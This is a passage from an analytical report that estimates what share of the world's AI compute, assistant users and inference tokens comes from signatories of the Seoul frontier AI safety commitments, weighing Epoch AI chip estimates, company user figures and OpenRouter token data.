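Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) bases the OpenAI figure on the 1.9 gigawatts of capacity that OpenAI had disclosed, converted to chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing was close, at 1.64 million. The Anthropic figure is less reliable because it starts from a memo about Anthropic that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors.

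For Google, Epoch started from about 5 million H100-equivalents that the company owned. It assumed that 69% were up and running and that 46% of those worked for DeepMind, which gives 1.58 million. The 46% could plausibly be anything from 32% to 67%. Meta's allocation is just as uncertain, because the company also uses huge numbers of chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see. (The documentation has a slightly higher figure for SpaceXAI, 0.635 million, which makes no difference to the totals here.)

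The five medians add up to 6.1 million. For the world total, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Chips take time to install, so fewer were operating. If the delay is one quarter, about 16 million were running at the end of the year, and if it is two quarters, about 12 million were. That gives three coverage ratios:

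- 6.1 / 16 = 38%, with a delay of one quarter
- 6.1 / 12 = 51%, with a delay of two quarters
- 6.1 / 20 = 31%, counting every chip sold

The range of 31% to 51% is wider than necessary. Epoch's Google and Meta figures already exclude chips that weren't yet running, so dividing by 20 million compares operating chips with sold ones. Adding those idle chips back in the same proportions raises the five developers' total to about 7.1 million, or 36% of chips sold. A two-quarter delay would also shrink Google's and Meta's operating fleets, lowering the total to about 5.6 million and coverage to 47%. The 38% figure is the best central estimate because it uses roughly the same delay in the numerator and denominator.

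The intervals in the table matter more than the delay. The five developers would have 27% of the 16 million if all were at the bottom of their intervals and 55% if all were at the top, but neither is likely. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the 90% range would be very roughly 33% to 47%. But they aren't fully independent, because Google's and Meta's figures depend on the same assumptions about sales and delays.

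Fifteen signatories are missing from the sum altogether. Most are small by comparison, but Epoch says that it doesn't know much about the scale of Amazon's and Microsoft's own model development and that both could be quite rich in compute. Google's and Meta's recommender systems are missing too. They fall outside the scope clause, but they belong in a count of all the AI that signatories make. On Epoch's central assumptions, these and the two companies' other internal uses took about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, enough to raise coverage from 38% to 48%. The five-developer figure is therefore a floor for signatories, in the sense that filling the gaps can only raise it. (It's not a guaranteed minimum, since the five estimates could themselves be too high.)

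Epoch's likely candidates for the remaining 62% include smaller language-model developers, companies running open-weight models, and systems for images, biology, robotics and recommendations, so not all of it is frontier AI outside the commitments. The large absentees are all based in China, so Chinese companies' computing power helps show how much of the 62% could belong to serious rivals. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100-equivalents. Even if non-signatories used all of those chips for frontier models, the five signatories would still have 86% of the two groups' combined computing power. Smuggled chips and foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent would lower that figure, as would non-signatories elsewhere, but probably not to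 38%.

### Chips in other companies' clouds

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic has relied mostly on Amazon and Google. Counting chips by user assigns them to the company that rents them, which fits the choice to attribute each model to its developer.

Assigning computing power to a developer is harder when a cloud company runs the developer's model for its own customers. A business can buy access to Claude through Amazon, for example, or to GPT models through Microsoft. Anthropic pays for the computing power used for these sales, so Epoch includes it in Anthropic's total. OpenAI didn't pay for the chips Microsoft used, and OpenAI's total probably excludes them. They could amount to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, or about 0.44 million H100-equivalents. They should count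 as OpenAI's under the developer rule, and adding that many would raise coverage from 38% to 41%.

Open-weight models leave a larger gap, because chip data can show who has the hardware but rarely whose model is running on it. When a hospital runs one of Meta's models on its own servers, the developer rule counts the use as Meta's, but no chip estimate assigns the servers to Meta. The same problem arises with DeepSeek's models, which count toward the non-signatories.

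Rental deals in 2026 have made coverage harder to measure. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's first large data centre in Memphis, and part of Colossus 2 for its own models. Google has agreed to rent another 110,000 SpaceX chips from October. Neither deal changes coverage, because SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed. But SpaceX also rents chips to Reflection AI, a start-up that hasn't signed. Those chips are no longer covered if they are counted by user, but they are still covered if they are counted by owner.

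Coverage by user is likely to rise even if nobody else signs. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI had been quadrupling its computing power every year while the world's tripled. In an illustration by Epoch, two companies that start at 20% and keep up that pace would have about 80% within five years. Epoch doesn't offer this as a forecast, and the companies would have trouble getting enough chips.

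### Chips by owner

Measuring by ownership gives a much higher figure. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. (Epoch's newsletter gave their combined share as about two-thirds.) The first four have signed the Seoul commitments, but Oracle hasn't, so its share has to be subtracted.

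According to Epoch figures in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, Microsoft just under 3.5 million, Amazon roughly 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. The four signatories, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, had about 13.25 million in total, or 66% of the 20 million sold. SpaceXAI's data centres add nearly 3 percentage points.

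The five developers had 31% of the same 20 million when chips are counted by user, or 36% after the adjustment for idle chips. Coverage is roughly twice as high by owner, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent chips to thousands of customers who have not signed any commitments. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns all rented chips to the cloud company, so a bank's fraud detector running in Microsoft's data centre counts as a signatory's AI. Google's and Meta's recommender systems also count. A few chips, those OpenAI rents from Oracle, are covered when counted by user but not by owner.

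The 66% figure overstates what the Seoul commitments cover, because Amazon promised to assess its own frontier models but did not promise to check what its customers train. The owner count is better suited to a policy requiring cloud companies to vet their largest customers or cut off dangerous ones, since it would show how much of the world's computing capacity a deal with a handful of companies could reach.

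Counting coverage by who owns the computing power leads to odd priorities for recruiting signatories. Oracle owns about as much AI computing power as all Chinese companies combined, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent and Xiaomi, so its signature would add about as much coverage as all of theirs. Yet Oracle mainly rents its chips to others, and the Seoul text would require very little of it.

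### Why use compute at all?

The case for compute is that more of it produces more capable models, which can do more harm, and that a developer can count it before anyone has used the model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes compute limits as a trigger for pausing AI development, calls them a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" for risk and says they are objective and allow early intervention. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that compute is easy to quantify and detect, and that only a few companies make the chips.

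The link between compute and capability weakens as training methods improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. At a factor of 3, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two years. At a factor of 60, the same drop would take about seven months. That range is very wide for a rule with a fixed compute threshold, but even the slowest rate is fast compared with the pace of legislation.

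A developer can also use a model that somebody else has trained to build a capable one of its own. Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that distillation may keep a comparably capable model below the threshold. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. If a non-signatory distils a signatory's model, total training compute barely changes and coverage stays near 96%, even though the commitments do not cover the capable new model.

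Finding better methods also takes compute, because researchers have to run experiments, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out. Companies with many chips should therefore tend to lead in efficiency as well. This is a reason to count installed chips, which include those used for experiments, rather than the operations in final training runs. The argument is weaker for distillation, which lets a developer benefit from experiments it never ran.

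Training compute can also understate what a model can do, because some models make up for less training with more inference compute, the computing used to produce an answer. They may reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that uses much more inference compute. Every legal threshold that the paper reviews counts training compute alone. Epoch similarly couldn't infer the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their test results for its list, because those models rely so heavily on inference compute.

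*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests using a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. This may predict a model's capability better, but it would make a poor denominator. On a log scale, a developer with ten times the compute gets one more point rather than ten times the weight, and the totals have the same problem as totals of capability scores. Counting installed chips by user is a simpler way to include inference, because the count covers the chips that serve customers.

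Even a perfect measure of capability would only loosely track danger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Sara Hooker, a prominent critic of compute thresholds, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted". For example, Epoch looked for biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none, so a count of training runs above either threshold leaves out all biology models, however hazardous. The Seoul commitments leave them out too, so this omission is less of a problem when compute is used to measure what the text covers than when it is used to measure risk.

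Developers can count a model's training compute before release, but outsiders mostly can't. Epoch rates only 9 of the 33 estimates on its list as high-precision, and none of those is for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch often infers training compute from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. These estimates aren't independent evidence that compute predicts capability, because they assume it does. Regulators with legal powers can demand the actual figure, but the Seoul commitments don't require companies to publish it.

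Defenders of thresholds concede much of this. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), argue that a threshold should only be an "initial filter" that selects models for further evaluation and risk assessment. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise rejects compute as a test of whether a risk is acceptable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats useful thresholds as compromises between what should attract scrutiny and what can be measured.

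This is a good defence of thresholds in law. If a filter selects a harmless model, the result is some unnecessary testing, and the evaluations that follow can correct the mistake. A coverage ratio has no later evaluations to correct the filter, so every model it selects counts in the denominator, and any model it wrongly excludes is missing from the result. Qwen-2.5 72B would be wrongly excluded if its capabilities were what mattered.

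Updating the filter also makes coverage harder to track over time, because a new threshold could change the coverage ratio even if no company signed or withdrew. More efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a regular expert panel to revise compute limits as efficiency improves. But the number of models is also growing, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* warns that a static threshold would place an increasing burden on developers and regulators, which is a reason to raise it.

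## Deployed users

A user count measures how many people rely on AI, while computing power measures only what developers could do with their chips. Companies also announce their user numbers often. The total is everyone who uses an AI product, and the covered part is everyone who uses one from a signatory. Unlike a chip, though, a person can belong to both the covered and uncovered groups, for example by using ChatGPT at work and DeepSeek at home.

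### Who counts as a user

Companies report daily, weekly or monthly users. Longer periods include more occasional users, so they give more weight to products that people open only occasionally. Suppose a covered assistant has 100 people who use it daily and 20 who open it once a month, while an uncovered one has 20 who use it daily and 100 who open it once a month. If nobody uses both, coverage is 83% by daily users and 50% by monthly users.

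Whether users are counted daily or monthly also affects how fast a product seems to be growing. According to IANS's *Gemini app now has 950 million monthly active users* (2026), daily users of Google's Gemini app tripled in the year to July 2026. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that monthly users rose by only 54% in the year to October. People seem to be opening the app more often, but Alphabet's results don't include a daily total.

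A bigger choice is whether to count only people who open an assistant or also those who encounter AI inside search, office software and social media. For Meta, this could change the answer by a factor of more than 300. Veiga (2026) reports in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada have set up accounts for Meta's new AI agent, Muse. But Meta (2026) says that 3.64 billion people a day used its apps in September, and most of them see posts that its AI systems have ranked. The number who talk to its older assistant, Meta AI, is somewhere below 3.64 billion. According to TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*, Mark Zuckerberg says people talk to Meta AI mostly in WhatsApp, so many of them probably opened the app to message a friend.

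Google's search engine is similar. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) describes AI Overviews (AI-written answers above the search results) and AI Mode (a conversational version of search) as "one seamless search experience". Someone who looks up a train time and glances at the overview has used a language model, perhaps without noticing. In *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) claims that Google brings AI to "billions of people every day" through all its products.

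The number of accounts can also differ from the number of people. Someone with separate work and private accounts may count twice, while a family that shares one account may count once. Company figures probably also leave out people who use a model through another firm's app, although the developer rule counts them as the model developer's users.

### The latest figures

The table below mixes periods and types of use, so it isn't a ranking.

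| Product | Developer signed? | Stated figure | What it counts | Date | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 1.2 billion | Weekly users | September 2026 | OpenAI's claim |
| Gemini app | Yes | Over 1 billion | Monthly users | October 2026 | Alphabet's claim |
| Muse | Yes | Over 10 million | Accounts in the US and Canada | October 2026 | Meta's claim |
| Facebook, Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp | Yes | 3.64 billion | Daily users of any of the apps | September 2026 | Meta's claim |
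| Doubao | No | 157 million | Monthly users | December 2025 | Press reports |
| TikTok | No | Over 1.5 billion | Monthly users | December 2025 | Press report |

OpenAI said ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users in August and reached 1.2 billion by late September, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. In early December, OpenAI still put the figure at over 1.2 billion and said it had more than 100 million paying customers. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, notes that the paying total combines consumers and businesses.

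Both ByteDance figures come from *China’s ByteDance could be forced to sell TikTok U.S* (Gordon, 2025), which calls Doubao China's most-used AI app. They are about a year older than the other figures, which date from 2026, so a direct comparison would overstate the signatories' share of users.

### Why the figures can't be added

Adding ChatGPT's users to Gemini's gives 2.2 billion, but anyone who uses both counts twice. Anyone who uses both a covered and an uncovered assistant also counts twice, which changes what "coverage" means.

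Let S be the number of people who use at least one covered assistant, U the number who use at least one uncovered assistant, and O the number who use both kinds. Adding S and U counts the O people twice, so the total number of users is S + U − O. There are then two coverage ratios:

- Share using any covered assistant = S / (S + U − O)
- Share using only covered assistants = (S − O) / (S + U − O)

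If 1.5 billion people use covered assistants (S), 0.5 billion use uncovered ones (U), and 0.2 billion use both (O), there are 1.8 billion users in total. Of these, 83% use a covered assistant and 72% use only covered assistants. Ignoring the overlap would give 1.5 out of 2.0 billion, or 75%, which matches neither share.

The first ratio measures the share of users who use at least one covered assistant, and the second measures the share who use only covered assistants. The gap between them grows as more people use both covered and uncovered assistants. If all 0.5 billion users of uncovered assistants also used a covered one, the first ratio would be 100% and the second 67%. Persuading the remaining developers to sign would then raise the second ratio by 33 percentage points and leave the first unchanged.

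### An estimate from real figures

Late 2025 is a good date for a comparison because the ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao figures from then are only a couple of months apart. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and Gemini had 650 million monthly users. S was between 0.80 billion, if every Gemini user also used ChatGPT, and 1.45 billion, if none did.

The uncovered companies had at least 0.16 billion users, because Doubao alone had that many. Doubao was the most-used AI app in China, so none of the other five large uncovered companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent and Xiaomi) can have had an app with more users there. Six apps as popular as Doubao, with no users in common, would have had 0.94 billion users in total.

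| Case | S, billions | U, billions | O, billions | Any covered assistant | Only covered assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least favourable to signatories | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0 | 46% | 46% |
| Middle | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 71% | 65% |
| Most favourable | 1.45 | 0.16 | 0 | 90% | 90% |

The middle row uses rough midpoints for S and U and a guess for the overlap, O. O is probably small, because OpenAI and Google don't offer their assistants in mainland China, where most of Doubao's users presumably live. If O were larger, the first ratio would rise and the second would fall, possibly below 46% in the worst case.

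That worst case isn't very plausible. It requires that six Chinese apps be equally popular and share no users, and that every Gemini user also use ChatGPT. The calculation also leaves out Meta AI, Microsoft's Copilot, Claude and xAI's Grok, all from signatories, and uses ChatGPT's weekly user count in place of its monthly one. Correcting for these would raise S. Including people outside China who use DeepSeek or Qwen, and users of small developers' assistants everywhere, would lower S, but probably by less. Between 70% and 90% of assistant users were probably using a covered assistant at the end of 2025.

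Since then, ChatGPT has grown by 50% and Gemini by 54%. If the uncovered assistants also grew by about half, coverage has hardly changed. If they doubled, the middle figure for any covered assistant has fallen from 71% to about 64%, even though the signatories gained hundreds of millions of users.

A count that includes AI inside other products depends even more on how many users the products share. For example, Meta's apps and TikTok both use AI to choose what people see. If these were the only products, with Meta's covered (S = 3.64 billion) and TikTok not covered (U = 1.5 billion), 71% of people would use a covered product if nobody used both. If every TikTok user also used one of Meta's apps, 100% would, but only 59% would use only covered products. These figures are only an illustration because they mix Meta's daily users with TikTok's monthly ones. The Seoul commitments don't apply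 to either company's ranking system, so none of these percentages measures what the commitments cover. Counting people who open an assistant is closer to the text of the commitments.

### Free users and small models

Someone who uses a signatory's assistant may not be using frontier AI. Rijo reports that free Gemini accounts have had access only to Flash-Lite, a lightweight model, since 9 October 2026. Google released the much stronger Gemini 4 Argon four days later, but consumers can get it only on the two more expensive plans, AI Pro and Ultra. Flash-Lite almost certainly falls outside the scope clause, so free Gemini users are using a signatory's product but not a model that the commitments cover.

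These users could make up most of the total. OpenAI's paying customers are about 8% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Free users may get some access to a frontier model, and subscribers may mostly use smaller ones. But if only paying customers used frontier models, more than a billion ChatGPT users would drop out of the numerator.

Coverage would then fall sharply, unless the denominator also excluded people who use non-frontier models. That might exclude most of Doubao's users too, since Gordon notes that ByteDance's language models aren't necessarily China's most powerful. Coverage could then end up higher than before. No company publishes user numbers by model in enough detail to settle this.

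It still seems reasonable to include free users in a count of people who depend on signatories, provided nobody presents it as a count of people who use covered models. The Seoul commitments deal with severe risks, such as a model that helps someone attack a power grid, and a person's exposure to those risks depends little on which model they use. Free users also depend on the company because it chooses which model runs the free service and can replace it overnight.

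### People who never use AI

A more serious problem is that a user count leaves out people who are affected by AI but don't use it themselves. If someone uses an AI model to shut down a water company's pumps, the households that lose their water are harmed even if they have never used a chatbot. The count also leaves out non-users whose job applications are sorted with AI or whose doctors rely on it.

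Counting everyone whom AI affects would not fix this, because a cyberattack or an engineered disease could reach almost anyone, whether it started with a signatory's model or someone else's. If all eight billion people on Earth are exposed to both, then S, U and O are each eight billion. The share of people affected by a covered developer is 100%, and the share affected only by covered developers is 0%. Both figures would stay the same if half the signatories withdrew, as long as at least one signatory remained and at least one developer was not covered.

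Counting affected people works better for harms that stay close to a particular product. For instance, a hospital could count the patients whose scans a signatory's model reads, and a government could count the people whose benefit claims a signatory's model processes. These counts would be useful, but they mostly cover ordinary errors and unfair decisions, not the severe risks that the companies addressed in Seoul. Those require a measure of risk that reflects how much harm a use could do and to how many people.

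### China and the global average

A global ratio can also hide places, most clearly China, where very few people use a covered assistant. Apart from the Chinese companies Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI, hardly any signatory officially offers an assistant there, and the market leader comes from ByteDance, which has not signed. A third of the large Chinese developers counted earlier have signed, but they probably serve a far smaller share of Chinese users.

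Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the world outside China has 1 billion assistant users, 98% of whom use a covered assistant, and China has 500 million, 10% of whom do. The global figure is then 69%, which is far from the figure for either place. It would fall if assistants became more popular in China, even if the signatories and the assistants used outside China stayed the same.

The United States is at the other extreme. Comscore, which measures online audiences, estimated that ChatGPT received 50% and Gemini 30% of American prompts across seven assistants in June 2026. Those two bring coverage to at least 80%, although this is a share of prompts rather than people. Rijo notes that Comscore didn't disclose its panel sizes or margins of error for these series.

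The case for recruiting a company depends on whether coverage is measured nationally or globally. On the middle estimate for late 2025, ByteDance's signature would have raised global coverage by at most 10 percentage points, because Doubao's 157 million users were about a tenth of the total. If nearly all the users of uncovered assistants were in China, it would have raised coverage there by up to 29 points. A government that wants to know whether its residents' assistants come from signatories should therefore use a national count, and an international body should probably publish separate figures for each country.

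### What a user count is good for

This measure is best suited to showing how many people depend on companies that have made voluntary safety commitments. That number matters for accountability because if OpenAI broke its commitments, over a billion people would have some reason to care, and many could switch to another assistant. Counting each user equally makes sense here for roughly the same reason it does in an election, where people who follow politics closely still get one vote each.

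Weighting users equally makes less sense if the aim is to measure how much AI the commitments cover. Someone who asks for a recipe once a week counts as one user, and so does a programmer who runs thousands of AI agents day and night. If either of them switches from a signatory's model to DeepSeek's, the number of covered users falls by one, even though the programmer's switch moves far more AI activity. Activity also seems to be growing faster than the number of users. Gemini's monthly users rose by 54% in a year, while the traffic that Google's models handled for outside developers more than quadrupled.

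## Inference tokens

Measured by inference tokens, coverage is the signatories' share of all the tokens that models process in use. This measure gives a programmer running thousands of agents far more weight than a person asking one question about a recipe. Tokens can be added up, as compute can, and some companies announce totals every few months. But the companies don't all count the same things, and several of the largest announce no total.

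### What a token count includes

A total normally includes both the tokens a model reads (input) and the tokens it writes (output). Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) covers traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies. For most of the OpenAI models it lists, at least 96% of the tokens are input. A company with that share of input would report a total at least 25 times smaller if it counted only output.

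Agents are a large part of the reason. TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) notes that they repeatedly look things up, read their context, call tools and process the results. At each step, the model may read the whole history again. Suppose a coding agent does this for 50 steps, starting with 20,000 tokens of code and instructions and adding 2,000 after each step. It will read 3.45 million tokens in total, although the text it reads is under 120,000 tokens long.

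Most of that rereading costs the developer little, because it can store (cache) its earlier processing of the same text. ChangeRadar's *OpenAI* (2026), a price tracker, lists GPT-5.5 at $5 per million fresh input tokens, $0.50 per million cached ones and $30 per million output tokens. In late November, out of every 1,000 tokens that another OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Sol, processed on OpenRouter, about 915 were cached input, 76 were fresh input and 9 were output. Leaving out the cached tokens would make the total nearly 12 times smaller.

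Reasoning models also write long intermediate steps that the user may never see. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* cites an analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the version before it. A request to either version still produces one answer.

Developers also turn images, sound and video into tokens. A single AI-generated video can take tens of millions of tokens, according to *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* (Yang, 2026). OpenAI charges eight times as much for an audio token as for a text token sent to the same voice model, so the two aren't equal units even in its own pricing. It charges for live speech translation by the minute, and a token total may not include that use.

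Even plain text has no standard token count. Each developer has its own tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. If one tokenizer cuts a page into 1,000 tokens and another into 1,300, the second developer will report 30% more use for the same page.

### The published totals

The totals also cover different products. Pichai (2026) says in *I/O 2026* that Google processes over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month "across our surfaces", seven times as many as a year earlier. That is about 107 trillion a day. Only a quarter pass through Google's APIs, which let other companies' software use a model. Most of the rest presumably comes from Google's own products, such as the AI answers in its search engine.

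OpenAI last published a rate in March 2026, when its APIs processed more than 15 billion tokens a minute, or about 22 trillion a day (OpenAI, 2026), up from 6 billion a minute in October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). Neither figure includes ChatGPT. Google's headline total is about five times OpenAI's March figure, but Google's APIs handled only about a quarter more tokens than OpenAI's had two months earlier.

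China's official figure is 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, up from 100 trillion at the end of 2025. Zhang (2026), who reported it for the Chinese news service ECNS, adds that no independent data was available to check it. Xinhua's *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025* (2026) gives the total for 2025, an average of 58 trillion a day. TechNode reports more than 500 trillion a day as of June 2026.

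TechNode reported in March that ByteDance's Doubao model was handling over 120 trillion tokens a day. In June it handled 180 trillion a day, according to TMTPost's *Doubao Model Daily Token Usage Hits 180 Trillion* (2026).

| Source of tokens | Developer signed? | Trillions a day | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | Yes | 107 | May 2026 |
| Google, APIs only | Yes | 27 | May 2026 |
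| OpenAI, APIs only | Yes | 22 | March 2026 |
| China, official figure | Mixed | 140 | March 2026 |
| China, reported figure | Mixed | 500 | June 2026 |
| ByteDance's Doubao | No | 120 | March 2026 |
| ByteDance's Doubao | No | 180 | June 2026 |

The rows overlap, so they can't simply be added. Google's total includes its APIs, and China's presumably includes Doubao. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber reports that Google's API traffic has grown since May, reaching 22 billion tokens a minute (32 trillion a day) by July (*Yapay zekâ yatırımları meyve verdi*, 2026).

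### China's jump from 140 to 500 trillion

The Chinese figures imply that use grew 3.6-fold in three months. Use of Doubao, which accounted for most of the March total, grew by only 50%. The rest of Chinese use would therefore have grown 16-fold, from about 20 trillion tokens a day to 320 trillion.

Some of that could be real. TechNode points to agents and faster releases of new models, and Tencent says its Hunyuan 3 model received 68 times more token calls in its first week than Hunyuan 2 did. But ByteDance also sells agents and has AI video, so it is hard to see why everyone else would have grown so much faster.

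Most of the jump seems more likely to come from a change in what the total includes. The June figure may include tokens from models that companies run on their own servers, which Yang describes as a fast-growing use that public rankings miss. It may also count cached tokens that the March figure left out. Both are guesses, because the report of 500 trillion gives no counting method.

The official figures and ByteDance's were hard to reconcile even before June. Doubao's use had doubled in the three months to March, so it was about 60 trillion tokens a day in December. Subtracting Doubao from the national total leaves 40 trillion for all other developers in December and 20 trillion in March. Their traffic is unlikely to have halved during a boom, so ByteDance and the government were probably counting different things.

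If China's total token use had grown at Doubao's rate since March, it would have reached 210 trillion in June, a reasonable low estimate to compare with the reported 500 trillion.

### From 18% to a range

The simplest estimate of coverage divides Google's 107 trillion tokens by the 607 trillion for Google and all Chinese use combined, which gives 18%. This is much too low because it treats every Chinese token as uncovered and leaves out every signatory except Google.

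OpenAI's APIs add 22 trillion. For Anthropic, the best available clue is revenue. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) gives $11.6 billion for April to June, or about $127 million a day, and many of its customers pay by the token. An index that ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* (2026) cites put prices at just over $2 per million tokens in June. At $2, Anthropic's revenue would buy 64 trillion tokens a day. But Anthropic is expensive. At four times that price, which is roughly its premium on OpenRouter, the same revenue would buy only 16 trillion. (Subscriptions have no fixed price per token, and free use brings in no revenue, so even this range is loose.)

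Even less data is available for the others. OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in March. If each accounted for 20,000 tokens a day, a figure that is purely an assumption, they would add 18 trillion tokens a day. Yang cites a Microsoft figure of over 500 trillion tokens for the first half of 2025, or just under 3 trillion a day. That figure is old, and part of it may belong to OpenAI under the developer rule because Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. There seems to be no public total for Meta.

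Some tokens inside China are covered too, because Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI have signed. These three companies' share was probably small in March, because Doubao's 120 trillion left at most 14% of the official total for all other developers, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek.

The table combines these figures, in trillions of tokens a day. Coverage is the signatories' tokens inside and outside China, divided by all the tokens in the row.

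| Case | Signatories outside China | All Chinese use | Signatories inside China | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google alone | 107 | 500 | 0 | 18% |
| Low | 145 | 500 | 0 | 22% |
| Middle, reported Chinese total | 220 | 500 | 25 | 34% |
| Middle, lower Chinese total | 220 | 210 | 11 | 54% |
| High | 300 | 210 | 21 | 63% |

The low case adds OpenAI's APIs and the smaller Anthropic estimate to Google's total. The middle cases put Anthropic at 40 trillion tokens and allow about 50 trillion for ChatGPT, Microsoft, Meta and the other signatories. The high case uses the larger Anthropic estimate and assumes the remaining signatories together process as many tokens as Google.

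All five cases leave out the use of non-signatories' models outside China, such as a copy of Qwen running on a German company's servers. Adding 50 trillion tokens for this use would lower the low case to 21% and the high case to 57%. A fair range is therefore about 20% to 65%. The Chinese total matters most, since replacing 500 trillion with 210 trillion raises the middle estimate by 20 percentage points without any change in what the signatories do.

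These ratios count all of the signatories' AI. Restricting them to frontier models could remove most of the tokens from both the numerator and the denominator. Vantage estimates that on 27 November, GPT-6 Luna, which costs $0.20 per million input tokens, handled 49% of OpenAI's tokens on OpenRouter, while GPT-6.2 Astra, which costs $24, handled less than 7%. Google probably also uses cheaper models for some searches, but its total isn't broken down by model.

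### OpenRouter

Few companies publish comparable totals, so people often use figures from OpenRouter, which counts tokens for hundreds of models in one place. Its rankings have shifted sharply toward Chinese developers.

In the week to 5 April 2026, Chinese models handled 13 trillion of the platform's 27 trillion tokens and American models handled 3 trillion, according to Yang. (The other 41% is in neither group, so the national totals may include only the most popular models.) According to *The AI ‘death zone’ is here* (Minevich 2026), a commentary by an investor, the Chinese share had passed 60% by August, and the American share had fallen to about 30% from roughly 70% a year earlier. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models' share of American companies' tokens rose from less than 10% to about 60% in a year.

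The Seoul commitments cover some tokens outside the American 30%, because some Chinese developers have signed them. In July, the five most-used models on OpenRouter came from Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba and Moonshot, in that order. All five developers are Chinese, and MiniMax has signed. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, has also signed, so tokens for its GLM models are covered wherever the models appear in the rankings.

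Nearly all of the American share presumably comes from signatories such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If MiniMax and Z.ai handled between a tenth and a third of the Chinese tokens, which is a guess, they would add 6 to 20 percentage points, bringing coverage on OpenRouter to about 36% to 50%. The remaining tenth of the traffic, from neither country, could add a little more.

OpenRouter is also small. OpenAI's 313 billion tokens on 1 July were 5.2% of the platform's traffic, which implies about 6 trillion tokens that day across all developers. That was around 1% of the combined total for Google, OpenAI's APIs and China, or 2% with the lower Chinese figure. The same calculation gives 34 trillion tokens for 27 November, more than five times as many, though other providers have surely grown as well.

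OpenRouter's customers are also not a representative sample of AI users. A router is most useful to developers who want to compare models and switch between them, often to save money. eWeek mentions a start-up, Lindy AI, that cut its running costs by 90% by replacing Anthropic's models with DeepSeek's. A bank that only wants Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic, and someone who types a question into ChatGPT doesn't use OpenRouter at all. A study that Yang cites found that programming accounts for more than half of the platform's use and that automated agents generate more than half of its output tokens.

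OpenAI's own figures show that its APIs were already handling 22 trillion tokens a day in March, more than three times OpenRouter's entire traffic at the start of July. OpenAI's traffic on OpenRouter in July was under 2% of its March API volume. OpenRouter therefore misses almost all of OpenAI's API traffic, but it may miss a much smaller share of a cheap model's traffic.

The shares are unstable too. OpenAI's was 3.2% on 26 July, 25.5% on 13 September and 3.5% on 20 November. Total traffic rose from about 30 trillion tokens to 49 trillion between 16 and 17 November, then was back near 32 trillion four days later. Swings that large suggest a few heavy customers or a promotion can change the rankings. A coverage ratio based on one week of OpenRouter data could be quite different the next month, so the platform is better evidence of how price-conscious developers choose models than of world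 coverage.

### Spending instead of tokens

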